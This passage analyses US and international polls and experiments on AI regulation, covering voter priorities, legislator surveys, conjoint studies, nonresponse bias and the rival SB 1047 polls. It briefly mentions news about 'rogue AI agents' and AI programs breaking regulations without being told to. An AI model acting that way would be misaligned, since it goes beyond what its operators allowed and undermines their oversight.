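Questions about AI alone give a different impression. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents did not have to rank AI regulation against other concerns, such as grocery prices, so the 77% is better read as a sign that few voters would object to a law.

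The two kinds of result may conflict less than they seem to, because AI can matter to voters through other issues. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than saw one in competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). A voter afraid of losing a job to AI would probably tell an exit pollster that the economy was the top issue. But this fear doesn't help a bill on outside audits much, since a safety audit of a model would not protect anyone's job.

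Data centers, the buildings that house the computers running AI, have made AI more of a local issue. They use a lot of electricity, and neighbors worry about their own electric bills. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters supported limits on building them, including 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. In Ohio, where data centers were an issue in the Senate race, voters who opposed one in their community backed the winning Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News exit polls (2026).

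Data centers did not necessarily win Brown the seat. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, so many of the opponents who voted for Brown would have done so anyway. To find an effect, pollsters would need to compare people of the same party who disagree about data centers. Even then, the result would concern land and electricity rather than the safety of AI models.

Polls give little evidence of how AI's importance to the public changed during 2026, because they mostly tracked attitudes. Attitudes changed a great deal before the spring and less afterward. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents and warnings from inside the industry.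 AI use had also grown, with 51% in the March poll saying they had used it to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Answers to other questions did reflect the events of September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described the rise in concern, drawing on a poll that YouGov and *The Economist* conducted from September 18 to 21. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In Quinnipiac's poll at the end of the month, 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can become more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their own daily lives worse, and half of Americans in the ABC News poll thought AI was good for them personally.

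Politicians talked about AI more during the campaign, regardless of how voters ranked it. Senator Bernie Sanders called it "a major campaign issue all over the country" (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, so he has an interest in describing the election that way. Still, legislators act on what they think voters will care about in the next election, as well as on exit polls.

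### The public and officials compared

Pollsters have rarely asked voters and officials the same question, so comparisons have to use similar questions. The table compares two polls of the public with three results from earlier sections.

| Who answered | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Congressional aides, undated | Look first to government, not industry, for AI regulation | 96% | 77% |
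| Registered voters, October 2026 | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |
| Members of Congress, public record in 2026 | Critical of AI | Nearly 60% | Under 15% |
| Adults, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |

The partisan gap on regulation is 19 points among the public, the same as among aides and smaller than among state legislators. The comparison with state legislators is the least fair, because they answered before ChatGPT's release and had to choose between formal regulation and a softer alternative, whereas voters could support "stricter" regulation with either in mind. In 2023, 68% of Republican local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues agreed with a similarly general statement, close to the 61% of Republican voters who supported stricter regulation three years later.

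Republicans in office and Republican voters seem furthest apart in the public record. Fewer than 15% of Republican members of Congress are critical of AI, while 47% of Republican adults think it is bad for society. Democratic members are about as critical of AI as Democratic adults are.

Part of that difference comes from the method. The poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos left almost no room for a mixed opinion, whereas the NOTUS database of members' statements has a mixed category. Comparing only positive views narrows the gap to almost 20 points, with nearly 70% of Republican members positive about AI and 51% of Republican adults calling it good for society. The remaining gap could come from Trump's support for the industry, campaign money, or members' sincere belief that AI will help the economy. Thomas Massie, a Republican representative who is leaving Congress, blames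 money. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it", he wrote of the AI industry, according to Newsweek.

A Republican legislator can safely disagree with half the party's voters about AI as long as few of them base their vote on it. Johnson rejected a slowdown in September 2026 although most Americans favored one, and exit polls show little sign that this was a leading reason for the Republican defeat in November.

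Voters and congressional aides both lean against overriding state AI laws. Doing so was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and only 37% of aides wanted federal rules alone. Opinion is less clear on which level of government should act. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters showed little agreement about who should regulate AI, and Ohio's Republican legislators were similarly divided a few months later.

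The British public puts more faith in regulators than MPs do. More than half of both left-wing and right-wing respondents told Sippy and colleagues that a government regulator's approval would make them more comfortable with AI, while only 6% of MPs in 2023 thought existing regulators had the skills to govern it. The questions differ, though, and the public may have pictured a competent regulator that does not yet exist. If MPs are right, a law that relied on existing regulators could reassure voters without making AI much safer.

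## Experiments with legislators and voters

Ordinary surveys can show that two groups answer differently, but not why. Hatz and colleagues, for example, could not tell how much of the rise in local officials' support for regulation was due to ChatGPT. Random assignment solves this problem by having a computer choose by chance which respondents see a message, or which version of a proposal they see. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in party, age, knowledge of AI and everything else, measured or not. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, what they saw caused the difference.

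Hatz and colleagues included a small experiment of this kind in both waves of their survey. A randomly chosen group of officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated how positive or negative AI's overall effect on the United States would be up to 2100, on a five-point scale.

Officials who read the sentence about future generations were slightly more positive, by 0.12 points, although the prompt might be expected to make people more cautious. The difference is equivalent to about one in eight officials moving up one step on the scale, and it could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from just below zero to 0.27. Opinion shifted much more in the year between the two waves, when the share of officials expecting a negative long-term effect rose from 35% to 55%.

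### Emails to state legislators

Before working with Jacobson on the questionnaire for state legislators, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance research lab at Purdue University, ran an experiment on what legislators do with information about AI. In late 2021, they and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all those in office, and randomly assigned each to receive one of six messages.

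The control message gave basic background on the think tank and linked to its website. Other messages told a story about AI or offered expert information with a fact sheet. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The researchers also varied whether the emails dealt with AI's economic and geopolitical effects or its social and ethical effects. Legislators could sign up for a webinar on AI that the researchers hosted in December 2021.

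Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Legislators who received a story engaged about 30% more than those who received the control message. Expert information worked about equally well, which surprised the researchers because governments put so much effort into giving legislators technical expertise. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics in both parties.

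The 30% is a relative increase. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control message, about 130 would have responded to a story.

The email experiment avoids the main weakness of the later questionnaire, which fewer than 2% of state legislators answered. The questionnaire's results leave out anyone who deleted it, but in the experiment a deleted email counted as a result, so the findings cover everyone on the list and not just those with an interest in AI.

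Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to engage. Engagement was also much higher in legislatures with full-time staff and larger resources than in those that meet for only a month or so a year. An organization that emails every legislator in the country will therefore tend to engage the offices that need its help least, although legislators new to the subject are more receptive.

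Stories may work better on some subjects than on others. In four email trials about climate change, each with roughly 7,000 recipients, American policymakers clicked on a fact sheet more often when the message was plain than when it used emotional language, striking numbers or an appeal to norms. State legislators in 2021 had probably received few emails about AI, so almost any concrete example would have been new to them. It is unclear whether a story would have the same advantage in 2026.

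### From a click to a vote

Schiff and Schiff measured attention, although they describe the stories as "persuasive". A legislator may click because a subject is new, because a headline is alarming, or to find out what opponents of the industry are saying, and sometimes the person clicking may be an aide. Neither clicking nor attending a webinar shows which side a legislator would take. A member who attends a webinar on facial recognition may leave wanting the police to buy more of the technology.

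The experiment with the invented audit bill comes closest to measuring how much priority legislators give AI. A legislator who spends ten minutes on AI takes that time from other work, which no survey answer requires. But ten minutes is a small amount of time, and the steps that stop most bills come much later.

Researchers can get closer to votes by running experiments that involve real bills. The political scientist Adam Zelizer described one such experiment, in a Southern state legislature, to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Working for a caucus, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills, met about 75 legislators, and randomly varied the information they received to see how it changed their positions. According to the center's summary of the interview, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If so, a webinar that only a few members attend could influence more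 votes than its attendance suggests, provided those members are the ones others ask about AI.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on an AI bill. The evidence on whether people still want AI rules that require them to give something up comes from the public.

### A choice between safety and innovation

The largest of these studies, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 the polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

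Respondents chose between invented proposals, each with three features that could take two values. A respondent might have seen this pair:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the regulation | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level at which it applies | National | International |

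Each respondent picked one of two proposals and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text that gave about equal space to the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Someone who picks Proposal 1 in the example might care about safety, trust the government or prefer national rules, and a single choice can't show which. Over more than 128,000 choices, each feature appears alongside every combination of the others, so the influence of the other features averages out.

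A proposal's purpose had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over technology firms and for international over national rules were each roughly three points.

The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation when the two were compared directly. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Without those pairs, the gap is about 21 points, which means that people chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time when the alternative promised innovation. By the same calculation, they chose government over firms about 53% of the time, and international over national rules about as often.

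A 61% majority is solid but well short of the 80% of American voters who preferred careful to rapid AI development in a Fox News poll. It is closer to the result of Scott Rasmussen's question about regulation and China, where about 57% of those who took a side were more worried about loose regulation. The populations differ, but both majorities were close to 60% when regulation competed with another goal that people value.

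Many respondents also seem to have held their preferences loosely. They chose the proposal listed first 56% of the time, and only 61% passed an attention check, a question about news sources that included an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Neither problem biases the main result, because the order was random and Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among people who passed the check.

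### Differences between countries

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
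| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leans to safety, could be chance | Government | National |

Respondents favored safety everywhere, but least clearly in China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries at an earlier stage of development may want the growth that AI promises. The Indian figures are also the least stable. The online panel included few Indians with little education, so the polling company gave some of their answers up to 17 times the average weight to make the sample resemble the country. According to the researchers' supplement, the weighted preference for safety falls just short of statistical significance in places including China and India.

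Preferences differed more between countries on the other two features. In Brazil, people slightly preferred to let technology firms develop the rules. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that people turn to other bodies where the state is less able to regulate a complex technology. The two leading AI powers were the only countries where people did not prefer international rules, so an international agreement on AI has the least public support in the two countries whose participation it most needs.

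Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, differs from what Americans want. The claim is right in direction, but respondents on average rated proposals of every kind above the midpoint of the scale, even those aimed at innovation or developed by technology firms. Many people who favor "regulating AI" would apparently accept rules that companies develop for themselves.

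The experiment also found that people on the left and right had similar preferences about all three features, although the researchers had predicted that the left would lean more toward government rules. By contrast, American state legislators had a 29-point partisan gap on formal regulation. But the researchers classified respondents as left or right by their opinions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not by party membership. The proposals also had no sponsor, so respondents could not tell which one their own side was supposed to like.

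### People of high status

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents who had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job with everyone else. These high-status respondents still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did, and they favored government over technology firms more strongly.

These respondents are not legislators, and the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. It is still relevant because most members of national legislatures have similar backgrounds. If the pattern carries over, officials will tend to agree with voters that safety comes first but give way sooner when a company argues that a rule would slow it down. The respondents' greater preference for government fits Democratic legislators in the United States better than Republican ones, so party probably matters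 more than status on that feature.

### Support after hearing both sides

The conjoint experiment made people choose between two goals but gave them no arguments about particular rules. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 American adults on proposals then before Congress and showed them arguments on both sides. The procedure, which the Program for Public Consultation's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes for a 2024 survey, puts people in the position of an elected official. They read a short briefing, judge the arguments for and against, and then recommend what their representatives should do. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text to make sure that it was balanced and presented the strongest arguments available.

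The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports these final recommendations on five domestic proposals and one treaty:

| Proposal | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use for AI that makes life-affecting decisions, such as in hiring or healthcare | 79% | 84% | 81% |
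| Government audits of such AI already in use, with power to require fixes | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure to the government, on request, of how such AI was trained | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| Ban on deepfakes in political campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| International treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 75% | 77% |

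On AI that makes important decisions, between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing. At least 36% must therefore have found an argument on each side convincing, and most people who did evidently ended up favoring the rules.

Support was also stable between March 2024 and the summer of 2025, moving by no more than four points on any of the five domestic proposals. Only support for the treaty on autonomous weapons fell by more, from 81% to 74%. The 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the 2025 survey sampled all adults, which could explain part of that change.

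Support was lower in strongly Republican states than in strongly Democratic ones. For audits, it was 72% in the quarter of the sample from the most Republican states and 83% in the quarter from the most Democratic ones. If the sample is representative, a member of Congress from a very conservative state would still find that a large majority at home favors audits. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9%.

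The audit proposal resembles the invented bill, but the government would do the auditing, and the rule would cover AI used for decisions about people's lives rather than the largest models. It also goes further than the proposals in most polls by giving the government power to make companies fix the problems it finds, yet 82% of Republicans favored it. In 2021–22, 45% of state legislators ticked a box for required risk assessments, but they had no briefing and answered before ChatGPT existed. The two results therefore can't show how much of the gap is a real difference between voters and officials.

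The Maryland survey showed every respondent the arguments on both sides instead of randomizing them, so it has no comparison group for measuring how much either side changed opinions. A large majority still favored these rules immediately after reading the best case against them.

In a political fight, people rarely hear both sides equally. Opponents of a bill can spend millions on advertising that presents only their argument, and voters may hear it from a politician they trust. Respondents also didn't face higher taxes or a worse product because of the rules. Their support therefore holds up against the argument that regulation slows innovation, but it hasn't been tested against effects that voters would notice in their own lives.

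### Demand that parties have not taken up

If most voters want rules on AI, a party could presumably gain by promising them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested one explanation of why parties in rich democracies had said so little about AI. The survey covered 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024.

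In the control group of 3,304 people, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 24% picked the correct description of how chatbots work from three options, fewer than would have by guessing.

Everyone else read one of three statements, assigned at random, each from an invented politician. The optimistic politician promised to promote AI because it would raise productivity and create jobs. The pessimistic one expected worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to promote AI and protect workers. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether the respondent would sign a petition on the subject.

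| Statement | Effect on wanting politicians to intervene | Effect on willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3 points |
| Balanced | Up 4 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant effect |

The optimistic statement is a randomized test of a counterargument, which the Maryland survey lacked. It lowered the demand for intervention only from 64% to about 61%. Reading the three-paragraph statement once did not reverse the majority, but a real campaign would repeat its promise of jobs and growth many times.

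Demand for intervention did not turn into demand for particular policies, however. All three statements, including the optimistic one that had reduced the wish for intervention in general, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. Reading anything about AI seems to have made respondents a little more willing to endorse the policies listed in the survey. A legislator would therefore learn little from the 64% about support for a specific measure.

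None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition, and two made them less willing. The statements also weakened existing opinions more than they strengthened them. For example, the optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention among people who had been pessimistic about jobs, and the pessimistic one mostly raised concern among people who had been optimistic. People still willing to sign a petition moved toward the balanced one.

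Battiston and colleagues conclude that this gives parties a reason to stay quiet about AI. Taking a strong position would move voters toward the middle and leave fewer of them ready to act, whereas parties usually look for issues that energize their own side. Committing to a position is also risky because parties can't yet tell which voters will gain or lose from AI.

The researchers had posted the petitions on Change.org, a public petition website, and respondents could sign them through a link at the end of the survey. Almost 43% had said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the whole sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. Part of the drop may reflect the position of the link, which the polling company would not let the researchers put next to the question. But signing took only a few clicks, far less effort than changing one's vote.

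This fits the 2026 exit polls, in which economic worries came well ahead of AI. Majorities still support AI oversight after hearing counterarguments and when asked to choose between it and innovation, but few supporters do much about it. A legislator therefore risks little with the public by voting for an audit bill or by leaving it in committee.

The effects of the statements also faded within about two months. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any particular policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so respondents had other major political news to think about.

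The study's starting point is also out of date. In 2024 AI barely appeared in party platforms or the parties' social media posts, but by September 2026 the two party leaders in the House publicly disagreed about slowing its development. Because the politician in the experiment was fictional, the results can't show whether voters would still move toward the middle after hearing opposing messages from leaders they already support or dislike.

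## How far the answers can be believed

Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment alike, but it can't make the people who took part resemble those who didn't. Most of the evidence on AI oversight comes from ordinary polls and questionnaires, which don't use random assignment and whose questions can steer people toward an answer. Unrepresentative participants or leading questions can each make a minority look like a majority.

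### Invitations and replies

A survey can describe only the kinds of people its organizers invite. Jacobson and colleagues emailed every state legislator on their list, and CivicPulse drew local officials at random, so people with no interest in AI could take part. The Institute for Security and Technology sought out people with relevant experience. The published Capitol Pulse results don't explain how the organizers found the congressional aides they surveyed.

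State legislators feature heavily in this research partly because they are easier to reach than members of Congress. Maestas, Neeley and Richardson (2003) noted this difference in access in *The State of Surveying Legislators*, a review of 73 articles published between 1975 and 2000. Walgrave and Joly (2018), in *Surveying individual political elites*, compared Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that current and former holders of top positions, such as ministers and party leaders, were less likely to take part, while regional politicians tended to be more likely. Surveys therefore provide the least evidence about the people who decide whether a bill gets a vote.

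Response rates vary from about 10% in some mail and online surveys of American legislators to about 90% in a few surveys of national parliaments. In-person interviews with politicians get response rates more than 20 points higher than questionnaires sent to them. Jacobson and colleagues call their rate of about 2% typical, but it is low even for an online survey. Their email invitation may be partly responsible. In a randomized trial (Giger and Pereira, 2025, *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys*), German and British local politicians were more likely to complete a survey if invited by post.

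A low response rate doesn't prove that the answers are wrong. In one study of American state legislators, about 30% replied to a mail survey and about 10% to an online one, yet both groups resembled the legislators as a whole. But researchers can check only the traits they have records of, such as party, sex and chamber. A sample can match the whole group on all of these and still include too many people who care about AI.

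### Checking the state legislators' answers

Three calculations show how much each kind of error could matter in the survey of state legislators, in which 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now.

If the 129 offices that replied were a random sample, the margin of error for a result near 50% would be about 8.6 points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 129), where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence). Support for regulating now would then lie between about 56% and 74%, still a majority.

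The sample also overrepresents Republicans, who made up 65% of it but 54% of all state legislators. This matters most for formal regulation, which 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favored. Overall support can be estimated by multiplying each party's share by its level of support, adding the results, and dividing by the two parties' combined share to leave out independents.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Sum | Support for formal regulation |
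|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey sample | 0.33 × 67 = 22.1 | 0.65 × 38 = 24.7 | 46.8 | 46.8 ÷ 0.98 = 48% |
| All state legislators | 0.45 × 67 = 30.2 | 0.54 × 38 = 20.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 ÷ 0.99 = 51% |

The correction moves support from just under half to just over half, but this three-point change is well within the margin of error, so the survey can't show whether a majority of legislators favored formal regulation. The correction also assumes that, within each party, legislators who replied had the same views as those who didn't.

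The most serious problem is that legislators who want rules on AI have more reason to open an email about AI. Suppose they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If they make up a share p of all legislators, their share of the replies is 2p ÷ (2p + 1 − p), or 2p ÷ (1 + p). Setting this equal to the observed 0.65 gives p = 0.65 ÷ 1.35 = 0.48.

| | Want to regulate now | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
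| Replies | 84 | 45 |
| Assumed response rate | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Legislators in the whole population | about 3,550 | about 3,800 |
| Share of all legislators | 48% | 52% |

If supporters of AI oversight had been twice as likely to reply as opponents, reported support of nearly two thirds would mean true support below half, even though the two groups' response rates would differ by little more than one percentage point. If opponents had been twice as likely to reply, perhaps because they feared new regulation, true support would be 79%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and weighting by party can't correct for it, because there is no record of how many legislators care about AI.

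The Ohio poll is more believable. According to Axios, 40 of the legislature's 132 members replied, and 29 of them (73%) wanted either the federal or the state government to regulate AI. If members who wanted regulation were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 57%, still a majority. That would mean response rates of about 39% among supporters of regulation and 19% among the others. A 20-point gap is much harder to believe than a one-point gap, especially in a recurring poll that legislators probably answer partly out of habit.

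The Ohio survey's weakness is that only 40 legislators replied. The margin of error is about 13 points, even after accounting for the large share of the 132-member legislature they make up. The Ohio figures are therefore less vulnerable to nonresponse bias than the national ones but more vulnerable to chance, and they cover a single state.

### Aides and anonymity

Some ways of getting more replies make it less clear whose opinion a survey measures. Researchers surveying New Jersey legislators about gender, race and ethnicity got more than twice the response rate they had by email when they phoned offices and asked chiefs of staff and aides to help. An aide can report a legislator's background accurately, but if asked whether AI needs regulation now, the aide may be guessing the legislator's view or giving a personal one.

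An aide's answer is easier to interpret if the questionnaire is clearly meant for aides, like those from Punchbowl News and Capitol Pulse. The survey of state legislators counted offices, so a reply could come from the legislator or from an aide.

Officials are a less reliable source on what voters think. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. If officials misjudge opinion on AI in a similar way, a legislator who says that constituents don't want an audit rule may be sincerely mistaken.

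*Elite Experiments* (2021), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva in which political scientists describe their own experiments, reports that officials were more likely to participate if they felt safe, for example because the researchers promised anonymity. But anonymity also prevents outsiders from comparing anyone's answer with a later vote, or finding out whether the same people answered two editions of a poll. The Ohio legislature could vote on an AI bill next year without anyone learning whether the 29 supporters of regulation voted for it.

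### Whether politicians answer like other people

Most experiments on question wording use members of the public, so their findings apply to officials only if officials respond in much the same way. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the results of identical experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12%. The groups also held similar attitudes on foreign policy once Kertzer accounted for demographics.

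Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, warned that the first result may be weaker than it looks, because many of the experiments may not have affected anyone, and two groups that both fail to react will seem alike. Guntermann and Lenz did confirm a strong correlation between the attitudes of elites and the public.

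A loaded question about AI may sway legislators' answers. The research is less useful for estimating legislators' views from public polls, because it mostly concerns foreign policy and officials split sharply by party on how to regulate AI. Jacobson and colleagues copied many of their questions word for word from an earlier survey of the public and experts, so researchers could compare the groups directly.

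### Vague words and missing options

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an article drawing on AI-assisted interviews, argues that poll answers depend on what people take "AI" to mean, and that policymakers can mistake confusion for settled values. It recommends that pollsters specify the kind of AI, the scale of its use and the stakes. The survey of state legislators did define AI, but its examples came from before ChatGPT.

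The answer options also affect the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Without that option, this last group would have had to pick a side or skip the question, and both other figures could have been much higher.

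One poll from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) shows how a missing option can reverse a result. AIPI asked 1,053 people whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no third choice, and 83% said slower. The same people were then able to answer "not sure" when rating the statement that it would be a good thing if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 50% agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Among political independents, 80% had chosen "slower", but more disagreed with the statement (43%) than agreed (35%).

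The two questions don't mean quite the same thing, since someone can want slightly slower progress without wanting it stopped. But a headline based on the 83% would suggest near unanimity, while one based on the other question would suggest a divided public. Legislators also choose "don't know" when it is offered, as the Ohio poll showed.

Another distortion is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. It probably affects people most when they know little about the subject, as many local officials said they did. The 74% of local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI may therefore be somewhat too high. Asking people to choose between two opposing positions, such as regulating now or waiting, avoids the problem. But people don't agree with every statement. In AIPI's poll, 73% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the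 industry themselves, but 66% disagreed with the statement that they didn't care whether something they were reading or watching was made by AI.

### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024 both sides of a fight over a real bill commissioned polls on it. Senate Bill 1047 would have made companies that spend more than $100 million on training an AI model write safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The polls asked Californians about the same bill within a few months of each other:

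| Who commissioned or ran the poll | Date, 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill | May | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI | July 9 | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | Early August | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | 70% | Not reported |
| AIPI with a skeptic of the bill | September 13–14 | 62% | 25% |

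The early August figures come from AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, and the May and late August figures come from The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. In August, support was 37 points higher in AIPI's first poll than in the Chamber's. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance could explain perhaps six points of that difference.

The wording accounts for much of the rest. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, the Chamber's pollster, Rosenblatt (2024), told people that the bill would create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The question gave no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety or the $100 million threshold, which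 would have excluded almost any startup.

The question just before it had prepared people for this argument. Rosenblatt told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, a very large number for a state with fewer than 20 million jobs, and asked how important it was for California to lead the industry. A push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, called the question about the bill "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen".

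AIPI supported the bill, so its polls needed checking too. Its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm, then gave arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents called this fearmongering and predicted that red tape would hurt small developers and drive companies out.

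The best check came in September, when AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. Their question, published in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, listed the bill's requirements, including audits, and mentioned the new state board and the lawsuits. It also included the opponents' claim that the bill would hurt open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. Of 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill. This is close to the 59% and 65% from AIPI's own wording, so that wording probably didn't inflate support much.

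Support shrank as the questions came closer to a political fight. When people in the joint poll read a fuller set of arguments, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they read who was on each side, with Elon Musk and the scientist Geoffrey Hinton in favor and Nancy Pelosi against, the split was 48% to 33%. In the July poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their own representatives to vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. Forty-seven percent said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote.

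The Chamber's poll is poor evidence of what Californians thought, but it helps show what a one-sided campaign could do. Maryland's researchers showed people arguments from both sides and still found large majorities for regulation. The Chamber showed its respondents only one side, and 28% remained in favor. Opponents of an AI bill who had enough money for advertising would try to make the public debate more one-sided, as it was in the Chamber's poll.

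### Sponsors in newer polls

Interest groups have continued to ask about AI in ways that favor their own positions. In November 2025, TechNet (2025), a technology industry association, reported that 69% of 1,978 registered voters thought a single national standard for AI was important so that startups could compete with bigger companies. The Institute for Family Studies, which argued against preemption, found Americans opposed to it by about three to one. Both findings could be accurate, because someone can like the idea of one standard that helps small companies and dislike the idea of Congress canceling state laws, even though the same bill might do both. Another of the institute's polls made preemption unlikely to win by asking whether Congress should give priority to making chatbots safer for children or to helping and subsidizing the AI industry, for example through preemption.

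Critics of such polls have interests as well. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) called a Blue Rose Research survey on AI and affordability a Democratic messaging document, because the survey's last slide gave its aim as finding rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a technology policy think tank that generally favors light regulation, but its objection is sound. Testing messages shows which ones work on people rather than what they thought beforehand.

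Even a neutral briefing draws attention to some things and away from others. When the Program for Public Consultation introduced its proposals in its 2025 questionnaire, it listed problems with existing AI programs, such as breaking regulations without being told to and treating some groups unfairly. Most voters will never have such a list in front of them when they think about AI audits.

### Findings that hold up

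The most reliable results are changes over time in answers to identical questions. If agreement bias adds ten points to support in both years, it doesn't affect the difference between them. Among local officials, agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% between 2022 and 2023. Nonresponse alone could produce that rise only if supporters' likelihood of replying, relative to everyone else's, had more than doubled in one year. Among Republicans, where agreement rose from 43% to 68%, it would have had to nearly triple. News about ChatGPT may have attracted some new respondents, but probably not enough to cause shifts that large.

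A question can change its meaning even when its wording stays the same, because an official who pictured facial recognition in 2022 may have pictured a chatbot in 2023. Shorter intervals between surveys reduce this problem. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, surveying about 1,300 adults each time. It used a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes its survey better suited to tracking opinion than a series of polls by different sponsors.

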